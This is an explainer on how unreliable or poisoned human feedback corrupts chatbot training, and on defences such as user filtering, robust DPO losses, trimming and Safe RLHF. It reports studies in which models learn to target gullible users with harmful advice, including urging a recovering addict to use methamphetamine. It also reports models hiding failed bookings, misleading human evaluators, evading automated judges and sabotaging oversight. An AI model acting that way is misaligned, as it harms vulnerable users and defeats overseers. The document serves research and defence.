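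The KL penalty doesn't prevent this either, because the best policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts. If a prompt reveals that a user is gameable, the share of gameable users affects only how often such prompts appear in training, and selecting the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can partly offset their rarity. If the top sixteenth were chosen from all conversations and gameable users gave the highest ratings, gameable users could make up 2% of all users and supply up to 32% of the thumbs up.

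The description of the user then works much like the secret trigger word in a poisoning attack, except that nobody chose it. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this arbitrary difference faster than it learned to use notes saying who was gullible. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may initially make a model more careful. When the only hints were subtle differences in what users wrote, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble in conversations with two turns.

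They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. This targeting was accurate enough to be worthwhile when half the users were gameable, but it might not be when they are rare. At the same rates, if 2% of users were gameable, only about 7% of those targeted would be. If harmful answers raised gameable users' ratings as much as they lowered other users' ratings, giving them to everyone targeted would lower the average. Targeting a very small minority therefore requires a much clearer cue, such as the explicit notes in the main experiment.

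Williams and colleagues also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before answering. They gave it two sets of notes about a restaurant owner who was struggling to stay off methamphetamine. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its reasoning that he needed the drug to keep his job, and its answer urged him to take some. When the notes said he was willing to examine his addiction, the model warned him about relapsing and offered to help him find other ways to cope.

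The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had not involved written reasoning. It answered no when asked in general whether recommending drug use was ever excusable. Khursheed and colleagues later found similar justifications in their character-trained models. But such justifications may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues needed an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed ones.

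### Safety data and automated judges

Developers would probably add some safety training to a process like this. Williams and colleagues mixed data from Bai and colleagues' public dataset or from PKU-SafeRLHF into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

A likely reason is that the safety data covered different situations. An example that teaches a model to refuse a request for a weapon does little directly to teach it how to respond to a lonely gambler who wants reassurance. Converting the data for KTO may have weakened it further, because the researchers split each preference pair into one approved and one disapproved answer. Many harmful answers had won comparisons in Bai and colleagues' red-teaming data, and the split turned them into approved examples.

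The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check conversations and veto harmful ones before the model trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried giving it a general instruction to identify harm, a written constitution, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using vetoed answers as negative examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples weren't additive when the two were combined.

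Judges were most useful where the harm was obvious. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations they let through were much less harmful than the model's average output. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. The judge usually missed this, even though it was given the tool's error messages and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception.

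Suppose, for example, that users give 3 points to an honest report of the error, 6 to a friendly suggestion that they reconsider the trip, and 8 to a false confirmation. Without a judge, training favours the false confirmation. If a judge filters out every false confirmation but few of the friendly suggestions, the suggestion becomes the highest-rated answer left in the data, and training favours it over the honest report.

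Even after a judge removes the worst conversations, the remaining ones can teach a model to give harmful answers. In the therapy setting, the model kept producing harmful answers although it had trained only on borderline ones that the judge had accepted. The most encouraging of these probably also earned the highest ratings, so each round of training pushed the model further towards encouragement. Once its answers became plainly harmful, the judge discarded them, but discarding an answer doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

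### Why standard tests looked normal

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test gives a model sentence openings and scores how offensive its continuations are. Training on gameable feedback often did not change the scores, even when every user was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

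None of these tests reproduces the conditions in which the model learned to be harmful. Quiz questions don't include notes about a dependent user, and a test for offensive words wouldn't flag a warm message encouraging someone to gamble. Even a test with realistic therapy conversations could miss the problem if it reported only an average. In a random sample of 200 users, about four would be gameable, so a model that harmed all of them would still behave properly with 98% of users.

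Adding safety data improved the trained models' scores on these tests without making them much safer in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the scores could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked. Automated judges recognised the obvious harm in conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester would not normally have access to these. The judges were still poor at spotting the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings.

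### From simulated users to real people

The most serious objection to this work is that all the feedback was simulated. In three of the four settings, the simulated users came from the same base model as the chatbot, so the chatbot may have learned partly to exploit that model's habits rather than human weaknesses. The simulated users also responded more consistently than people probably would.

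Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show what can happen, not how often it does. Their 2% result doesn't depend on most users resembling the simulated ones. People can reward bad answers because they like agreement, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the model did. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive, and encouraging someone's addiction to find out whether they approve would be hard to justify. The researchers also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have been responsible, but there are too few cases to establish that it was.

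Data from Claude conversations offer some support for the idea of a vulnerable minority. Sharma and colleagues found severe signs of vulnerability, such as several life crises at once, in about one in 300 conversations. They classed around 31,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in their sample, or about 2%, as showing moderate or severe signs. Vulnerable people don't necessarily reward harmful answers, so these figures don't measure how many users are gameable. But some users gave clear cues of dependence, such as calling the assistant "Master" or asking it to make everyday decisions.

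Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which used real feedback, shows a milder version of the same process. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, which explains why the trained models said goodbye so often. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where harmful encouragement would be most worrying. The reported safety results are averages, so they would not show whether the model treated a small group of users differently. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is weaker evidence of the same process.

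Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which real people judged the trained models' output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and articles and another to write programs. To reward answers, they used either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on people's choices between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

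They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to decide whether outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
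|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgements, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

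In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues' code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The question-answering model could do little except guess and sound convincing, and the reward could not separate correct answers from merely plausible ones. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

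Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. With the other changes but without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the original result may also have depended on using an older model or on having it answer without reasoning first. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models.

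Wen and colleagues defended their design in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They said that many developers shorten inputs and that people with little time cannot check a long text, so a reward model without the passage was a reasonable stand-in for such people. They maintained that the deception was unintended.

Even if the critics are right about the training, the human results show that a model trained on a reward that cannot detect errors can become better at getting real people to accept those errors. This supports the booking result, where users couldn't see that the tool had failed, but gives much less support to the therapy result, which depends on some people approving of advice they can see is harmful. The human results also can't test targeting, because a model usually has no information about the annotator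 who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who hold their own conversations with a model, as Bai and colleagues' workers did, are an exception.

### Spread to other behaviour

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned from gameable users consistently spread to new topics within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give risky advice consistently lied about failed bookings, even though it had never trained on them. Its reward had favoured leaving out unwelcome information, which could explain why it also concealed the errors.

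OpenAI researchers have found broader effects when the reward itself favours bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, and on a version of it trained without safety data. An automated grader rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, and counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

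Such answers became more common as training went on. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers compared versions from before this got too severe. They found substantial misalignment in many of the subject areas, and considerably more in the models without safety training. Some models' written reasoning included references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy". Because a reward is a single number and contains no examples of malicious behaviour to copy, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of a malicious character, which the reward made more active.

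Their grader rewarded bad answers throughout training, whereas a model earns most of its reward by behaving well when 2% of its users are gameable. This might confine the harmful behaviour to the users who reward it, but neither team tested the combination.

Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks for a higher reward, which is closer to the accidental flaws in user feedback. The model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive, made more false statements and more often sabotaged attempts to oversee it. An internal feature that the researchers had linked to toxic characters was also more active than before.

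## Filtering and reweighting unreliable feedback

Developers can try to remove bad feedback before training or give it less weight. The data don't record which labels are bad, so every such method relies on an assumption about how bad feedback differs from good. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting model can be worse than one trained with no defence.

### Judging people instead of single labels

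One approach assumes that people who give bad feedback do so repeatedly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, examines this approach for chatbots that learn from the public. It calls users who give honest feedback "helpers" and those who give false feedback "trolls".

A user's record is much stronger evidence than any single label. Suppose a classifier trained on everyone's feedback is wrong 20% of the time. It will then disagree with 20% of an honest user's labels and about 68% of the labels from a troll who reverses four in five. One disagreement multiplies the odds that the user is a troll by 3.4, while seven disagreements in ten labels multiply them by about 340.

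Ju and colleagues used cross-validation to find user labels that differed from a classifier's predictions. They divided the labelled data into several parts and trained one classifier for each part, using only the other parts. Each classifier then predicted the labels in the part it had not seen, so it could not have memorised a troll's answers there. The researchers tried dropping every label that differed from the prediction, dropping all data from users whose share of such labels exceeded a threshold, and dropping the worst users first and then the remaining doubtful labels. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining data.

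They tested these methods on 200 short messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe, with about ten messages per user. Half the users were trolls, most of whom gave false or random labels 80% of the time. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%.

| | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who label at random | Trolls who submit only unsafe messages and call them safe |
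|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop doubtful labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Dropping both users and labels worked best against trolls who reversed labels, and came fairly close to perfect removal. Dropping only users was less effective because these trolls sometimes labelled messages correctly, and the filter discarded those labels too.

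The last group of trolls most resembles a preference-poisoning attack, since they submitted only harmful material and approved of it. Every filter in the table made the classifier worse in this case. The messages were also deliberately hard to recognise as unsafe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same kind.

They also tried user-level filtering on real messages to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. A safety classifier's score for each message identified bad messages better when combined with the average score for the same user's other messages. The experiment did not test whether the method could detect false feedback.

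Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the method on about 94,000 actual thumbs up and thumbs down ratings of BlenderBot 3's messages. They trained a reward model to predict whether people would consider a message good. Dropping users who disagreed too often with the cross-validated predictions raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user feedback to those labels raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

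The test favoured crowdworkers because it used only messages on which three of them had agreed, which excluded the most disputed ones. It would also count feedback from users who see things differently as error. The modest gain from filtering therefore shows that the remaining users agreed more with crowdworkers, which only partly reflects greater honesty.

A reward model can also reduce noise by itself. Training a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no clear improvement. The team also trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to label all of the chatbot's messages. Training the chatbot on these labels instead raised the share of its new replies that the team's main reward model rated as good from 83.3% to 89.5%.

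### Trolls who are consistently wrong

Cross-validation relies on honest users outnumbering trolls, or at least agreeing with one another more than the trolls do. If most users coordinate to give the same false labels, the classifier learns those labels and the honest users look like the trolls. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed a remedy borrowed from essay marking, where some examiners are stricter than others.

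Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups while estimating how often each user calls the messages in each group safe. A user who labels at random provides no information, but one who reverses every label is as informative as one who gets every label right, because someone who knows about the habit can switch the labels back.

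Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. Even when 90% of the users were trolls who each reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When the trolls labelled at random instead, the method was often inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

It's impossible to tell from the labels alone which of the two groups is safe, because the data would be the same if helpers and trolls swapped places. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, which is reasonable for a decent chatbot's ordinary output but might fail in a small batch or on a hazardous topic. The method also needs each user to label about 20 messages, including some from other people's conversations, which raises privacy concerns. Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't provide the overlap between users that the method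 needs, because normally only one person rates each answer. Ilagan had too little computing power to compare the method directly with cross-validation.

Meta's later work on heart reactions relied less on filtering than on a separate safety reward.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

When each person gives only a few labels, there may be no useful record to judge. A developer can instead keep all the data and change the loss so that it allows for mistakes. Let $m$ again be the policy's current lead in implied reward for the recorded winner of a pair, so $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded choice. If each label has probability $\varepsilon$ of having been flipped, the chance of seeing this label is

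$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$$

The first term covers labels that recorded the person's choice correctly, and the second covers flipped labels. The negative logarithm of their sum is the DPO loss with a flip probability, which reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when $\varepsilon = 0$.

Conservative DPO uses a simpler formula:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

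Label smoothing treats each label as mostly one preference and partly the opposite one. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the smoothed loss as an upper bound on a loss that includes a flip probability. It also points out that the smoothed loss is biased, so minimising it doesn't recover the preferences people had before the flips.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a corrected version that removes this bias:

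$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss on a correctly labelled pair. The data contain that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed label with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m)$$

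The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, leaving $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean loss, and the denominator removes that factor.

In the earlier example, flipping 30% of labels at random cut the majority for the safe answer from 90% to 66%. Ordinary DPO would fit that 66% by making the safe answer's implied reward 0.66 higher than the other answer's. Conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would fit 56%, which reduces the lead to 0.26. The corrected loss recovers the original 90% and a lead of 2.20.

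The methods also differ in how strongly a single label pushes the policy towards the recorded winner. The table gives this strength as a multiple of $\beta$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

| Probability the policy assigns to the recorded choice | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Corrected DPO | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| DPO loss with a flip probability | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

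Conservative DPO pulls the policy back once its confidence in a label gets too high. Corrected DPO always pushes harder than ordinary DPO, even towards labels that are probably wrong, and relies on a larger number of correct labels to cancel the errors. If the policy can fit each pair separately, the errors don't cancel, and the loss on a pair with one label falls without limit as $m$ grows. The loss with a flip probability gives little weight to a label to which the policy assigns a very low probability, which is sensible if the policy is already right but harmful otherwise.

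### Flip probabilities that vary between pairs

A single value of $\varepsilon$ assigns the same flip probability to easy and difficult comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate probability for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, their predictability under the policy, and the gap between their implied rewards. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the policy. If the estimate for a pair exceeds one half, the loss pushes the policy towards the answer recorded as the loser, effectively correcting the label.

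The experiments flipped up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, making flips more likely for pairs with certain features. With ordinary DPO, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model's implied rewards on clean test pairs fell from 68.2% with no added flips to 51.9% at the highest flip rate. With corrected DPO, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. With the version that uses separate flip probabilities, it fell only from 73.1% to 70.8%.

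This comparison favored the method because the simulated errors followed the same kind of rule it was built to learn. The researchers did make the task harder by letting the method use only the lengths of the answers, although the simulated errors could also depend on other features. But none of the features identifies a hazardous subject. The proof that the estimates converge also assumes that the policy already predicts people's true preferences accurately, which a developer with corrupted data cannot take for granted.

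### Using the policy to find suspicious labels

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, use the policy's own preferences to decide which labels to trust. They don't correct any labels for the first 30% of training. After that, they find the pairs in each batch where the policy most strongly favours the response labelled as worse, and mix the ordinary loss on those pairs with the loss for the reversed label. They limit the total amount of mixing so that most labels stay unchanged. Throughout training, they also reduce the largest losses in each batch so that a few pairs can't dominate an update.

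They tested this on the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with no earlier safety training. The table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe after training with different numbers of random flips. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
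| Ordinary DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Corrected DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO was safest at every flip rate, and a second classifier also ranked it safest. But most of its advantage over ordinary DPO was present with no labels flipped. The original dataset may have contained errors, or the method may make DPO more effective on this model. As the flip rate increased from 0% to 30%, the share of unsafe answers rose by 9 percentage points with CompassDPO, 12 with ordinary DPO and 8 with corrected DPO. The results are therefore stronger evidence that CompassDPO is a better way to train this model than that it resists flips. Liu and colleagues did not test flips concentrated on one subject.

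### When all the flips concern one topic

In the earlier example, flipping 400 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs left 80% of the labels on one hazardous topic favouring the unsafe answer. Ordinary DPO trained on these labels gives the unsafe answer an implicit reward 1.39 higher than that of the safe answer.

Suppose the developer uses corrected DPO and cautiously assumes that 10% of labels have flipped at random. If random flips had reduced a larger majority to 80%, the original majority would have been

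$$\frac{0.8 - 0.1}{1 - 2 \times 0.1} = 0.875$$

The method therefore trains the policy as if 87.5% of people had preferred the unsafe answer, and increases that answer's lead to 1.95. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the formula gives 100%, and the lead would grow without limit. Setting the rate to the true average of 0.4% changes almost nothing. Conservative DPO at 10% reduces the lead to 1.05, but the policy's implied reward still favours the unsafe answer, as it would for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

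Setting a separate flip probability of 80% for this topic would fix the problem, since the formula would then imply that everyone had preferred the safe answer. But the labels alone aren't enough to estimate that probability, because they would look the same if nobody had flipped anything and 80% of people really preferred the unsafe answer. Estimating it requires outside information, which could come from having trusted reviewers relabel a sample from the topic.

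Methods that use the policy to judge labels have a related weakness. If the policy has learned the preference in the false majority of labels on the topic before CompassDPO begins correcting labels, the 100 honest labels will conflict with what the policy learned. CompassDPO may then reverse those labels or reduce their influence.

### Trimming the pairs that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes Trim-K, which removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped, then applies DPO to the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version requires guessing which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai had earlier shown that, for a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of this vector is the same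 whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it from corrupted data.

If an attacker has flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the gradient of the trimmed and attacked data differs from that of the full clean data by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest shift that a flip could cause among the remaining pairs. $B$ is the error that trimming causes even when the trimmed labels were correct, and is at most $4\beta K/N$. The bound holds for any choice of flips, including one by an attacker who knows about the defence. If training stays within a limited region, dividing the bound by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data constrain the weights, limits how far the final weights can move.

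The guarantee can still be too weak to protect a rare topic. In the example with 400 flips, suppose that $\beta$ and every relevant feature difference have size 1, and that only the 500 pairs on the topic affect the policy's behaviour there. Trimming might remove none of the flips, which would then change the average gradient by at most 0.004. The curvature in the direction of that change is at most about 0.00125, so the bound would allow the implied reward gap to shift by more than 3 points, enough to erase a substantial lead for the safe answer.

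The researchers used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped the preference labels on 30% of them, which they describe as a severe test. The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. For the column without flips, they configured the trimming methods for no attack.

| | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the largest shifts | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
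|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra penalty on moving the weights | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, where it ended up nearly four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. Dr.DPO did almost as badly, probably because honest labels have a high loss once the policy has started to fit the false ones.

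Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped the pairs that trimming would remove. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and Trim-K alone did slightly worse than no defence. The extra penalty provided most of the protection. A method designed for training data that don't represent later users did better still, ending up 0.103 away, but it was 0.096 away even when no pairs were flipped.

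A developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee no longer applies if $K$ is too small, and trimming discards useful data if it is too large. Setting $K$ for a 30% attack when the data was clean produced a divergence of 0.018. In a smaller experiment with a targeted attack on 5% of the labels, the extra penalty did more damage than the flipped labels, and Trim-K with the penalty ended up twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO.

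These policies were simple functions of fixed text features, and the researchers measured distance from a clean policy rather than harmful behaviour. In safety data, trimming may also remove the clearest comparisons first, because a refusal and a complete robbery plan probably differ more than two refusals do. Razin and colleagues' work on pairs of similar refusals suggests that the remaining pairs could weaken a model's refusals even if all the labels are correct.

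### Planted pairs that look ordinary

*Best-of-Venom* argues that the simpler defense, finding the corrupted pairs and deleting them, is ineffective against its attack, because the planted answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. They also contained no odd trigger word for a developer to search for.

The paper's results can also be used to estimate how well a filter based on disagreement would perform. A reward model trained on clean data agreed with 72.6% of the original labels in the larger of the two datasets. It agreed with about 61% of the planted labels, averaged over the kinds of pair that the researchers planted. The model therefore disagreed only slightly more often with planted labels than with original ones.

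The attack added 3,500 pairs to 349,000. If a developer deleted every pair whose label differed from the clean reward model's prediction, they would remove about 1,400 planted pairs and 96,000 original ones, or nearly 70 original pairs for each planted one. More than half of the planted pairs would remain. A real developer might do worse, because a filter trained on the poisoned dataset would learn to predict the planted labels.

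Knowing where each pair came from would help more. If one supplier provided all the planted pairs, a developer could compare that supplier's labels with everyone else's, as Ju and colleagues compared users. Attackers could respond by spreading their pairs over many accounts. The paper recommends getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using different sources for the reward model and for fine-tuning.

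### Honest users who disagree with the majority

A person can disagree with a classifier because they are lying, careless or different from most other users. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who each give ten labels, and it drops anyone who disagrees with the classifier on more than four. As before, ordinary users disagree with the classifier on 20% of their labels, and trolls on 68%. Twenty of the users are trolls, and 50 are honest people who disagree with the majority on half of the questions. These 50 people therefore disagree with the classifier on about half of their labels.

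| | Number of users | Chance of removal | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 20 | 94% | 19 |
| Honest users with minority views | 50 | 62% | 31 |
| Other honest users | 930 | 3% | 31 |

The filter catches nearly all the trolls, but more than three quarters of the people it removes are honest. It is about 19 times as likely to remove honest users with minority views as other honest users. The trained model would learn less about what that group finds harmful, but a developer who checked the model against labels from the remaining users would see an improvement.

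Apparently sincere disagreement was common in BlenderBot 3's data. When Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers messages that users had marked as inappropriate, a majority of the three workers considered 46% of them good. Even in conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, the workers agreed that 81% of the messages users had liked were good. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback from people who behave badly towards a chatbot may still be genuine.

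Ju and colleagues' filters also removed honest data. In the test with trolls who reversed labels, only 54% of the examples that the most accurate filter removed were ones it should have removed. When there were no trolls, filtering raised the classifier's error from 4% to 5% or 6%. A version that more gradually combined the scores for a label and its user kept the error at 4%, but was less effective against most kinds of troll.

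Latent class analysis could be worse for a minority than discarding their feedback. Someone who sincerely and consistently disagrees with the majority gives the same pattern of labels as a persistent troll, so the method would reverse their preferences and the model would be trained on the opposite of their opinion.

Developers should sometimes discount honest feedback, such as when a user with a gambling problem approves of advice to keep gambling. That decision depends on the harm the answer could do, which can't be determined from the user's disagreement with others. Ju and colleagues mention that trusted users could adjudicate, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. These reviewers could read the disputed answers before the developer removes anyone's feedback, although a panel drawn only from the majority might exclude feedback from the same people as the filter.

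## Limits placed on the training process

Other defences leave the feedback unchanged and limit what training can do with it, so that a model stays safe even if some of the reward is wrong. Whether such a limit helps depends on who runs the training. A developer with bad feedback wants the limit to work and can write it into the objective. Someone who downloads a model to make it harmful will leave the limit out, so only changes already made to the weights can hinder them. A fine-tuning service falls between these two cases, because its customers supply the data or the reward but the provider runs the code.

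### A ceiling on average harm

Safe RLHF replaces the single reward model with two models. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The policy then maximises reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \leq d$$

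The usual way to enforce such a limit is to train on $r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$, where the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm compares their average cost $\bar c$ with the threshold and updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive step size. While the average cost is above the threshold, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. Once the average cost is below the threshold, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. The developer decides how much harm to tolerate and doesn't have to guess in advance how heavily to penalize it.

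In the earlier bank robbery example, a reward gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the plan's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Suppose the plan has a cost of 2, a refusal has a cost of −2, and the threshold is −1.9. At 69% the average cost is about 0.75, which is above the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises. It settles at about 0.11, where the model gives the plan 2.5% of the time. A threshold of zero would be far too lax, because each refusal would offset one plan, so the model could give the plan half the time.

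A reward model fitted only to comparisons has no absolute measure of harm, so a threshold on its scores would mean little. *PKU-SafeRLHF* solves this with extra labels. Its annotators, working with an AI model, marked 265,000 answers as harmful or harmless, as well as comparing pairs. The cost model's loss therefore includes a classification term for each answer,

$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,c(x,y)\big)$$

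where $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. When the researchers compared the scores with people's safety ratings, zero fell roughly where people drew the line between safe and unsafe.

Three Llama models were each trained in two ways. In one, annotators balanced helpfulness and harmlessness in a single choice. In the other, annotators judged the two qualities separately, and the models were trained with Safe RLHF. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

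| | Helpfulness, single choice | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single choice | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements made all three models more helpful and two of them clearly more harmless. But a win rate doesn't measure how many answers were still harmful, and the researchers didn't test the limit with deliberately corrupted labels.

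Corrupted labels would lower the cost of unsafe answers through the classification term. If a share $q$ of the labels on similar answers call them harmful, this term is lowest when their cost is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the same log-odds that determined the reward gap. If 80% of the labels on a hazardous topic wrongly called the unsafe answers harmless, the cost of those answers would be about −1.39. With a threshold of zero, the policy could give such answers every time without breaking the limit, so they would not cause $\lambda$ to rise. A threshold of −1.9 wouldn't help much either if the topic made up 0.5% of prompts and all other answers had a cost of −2, because the average cost would still be about −2.

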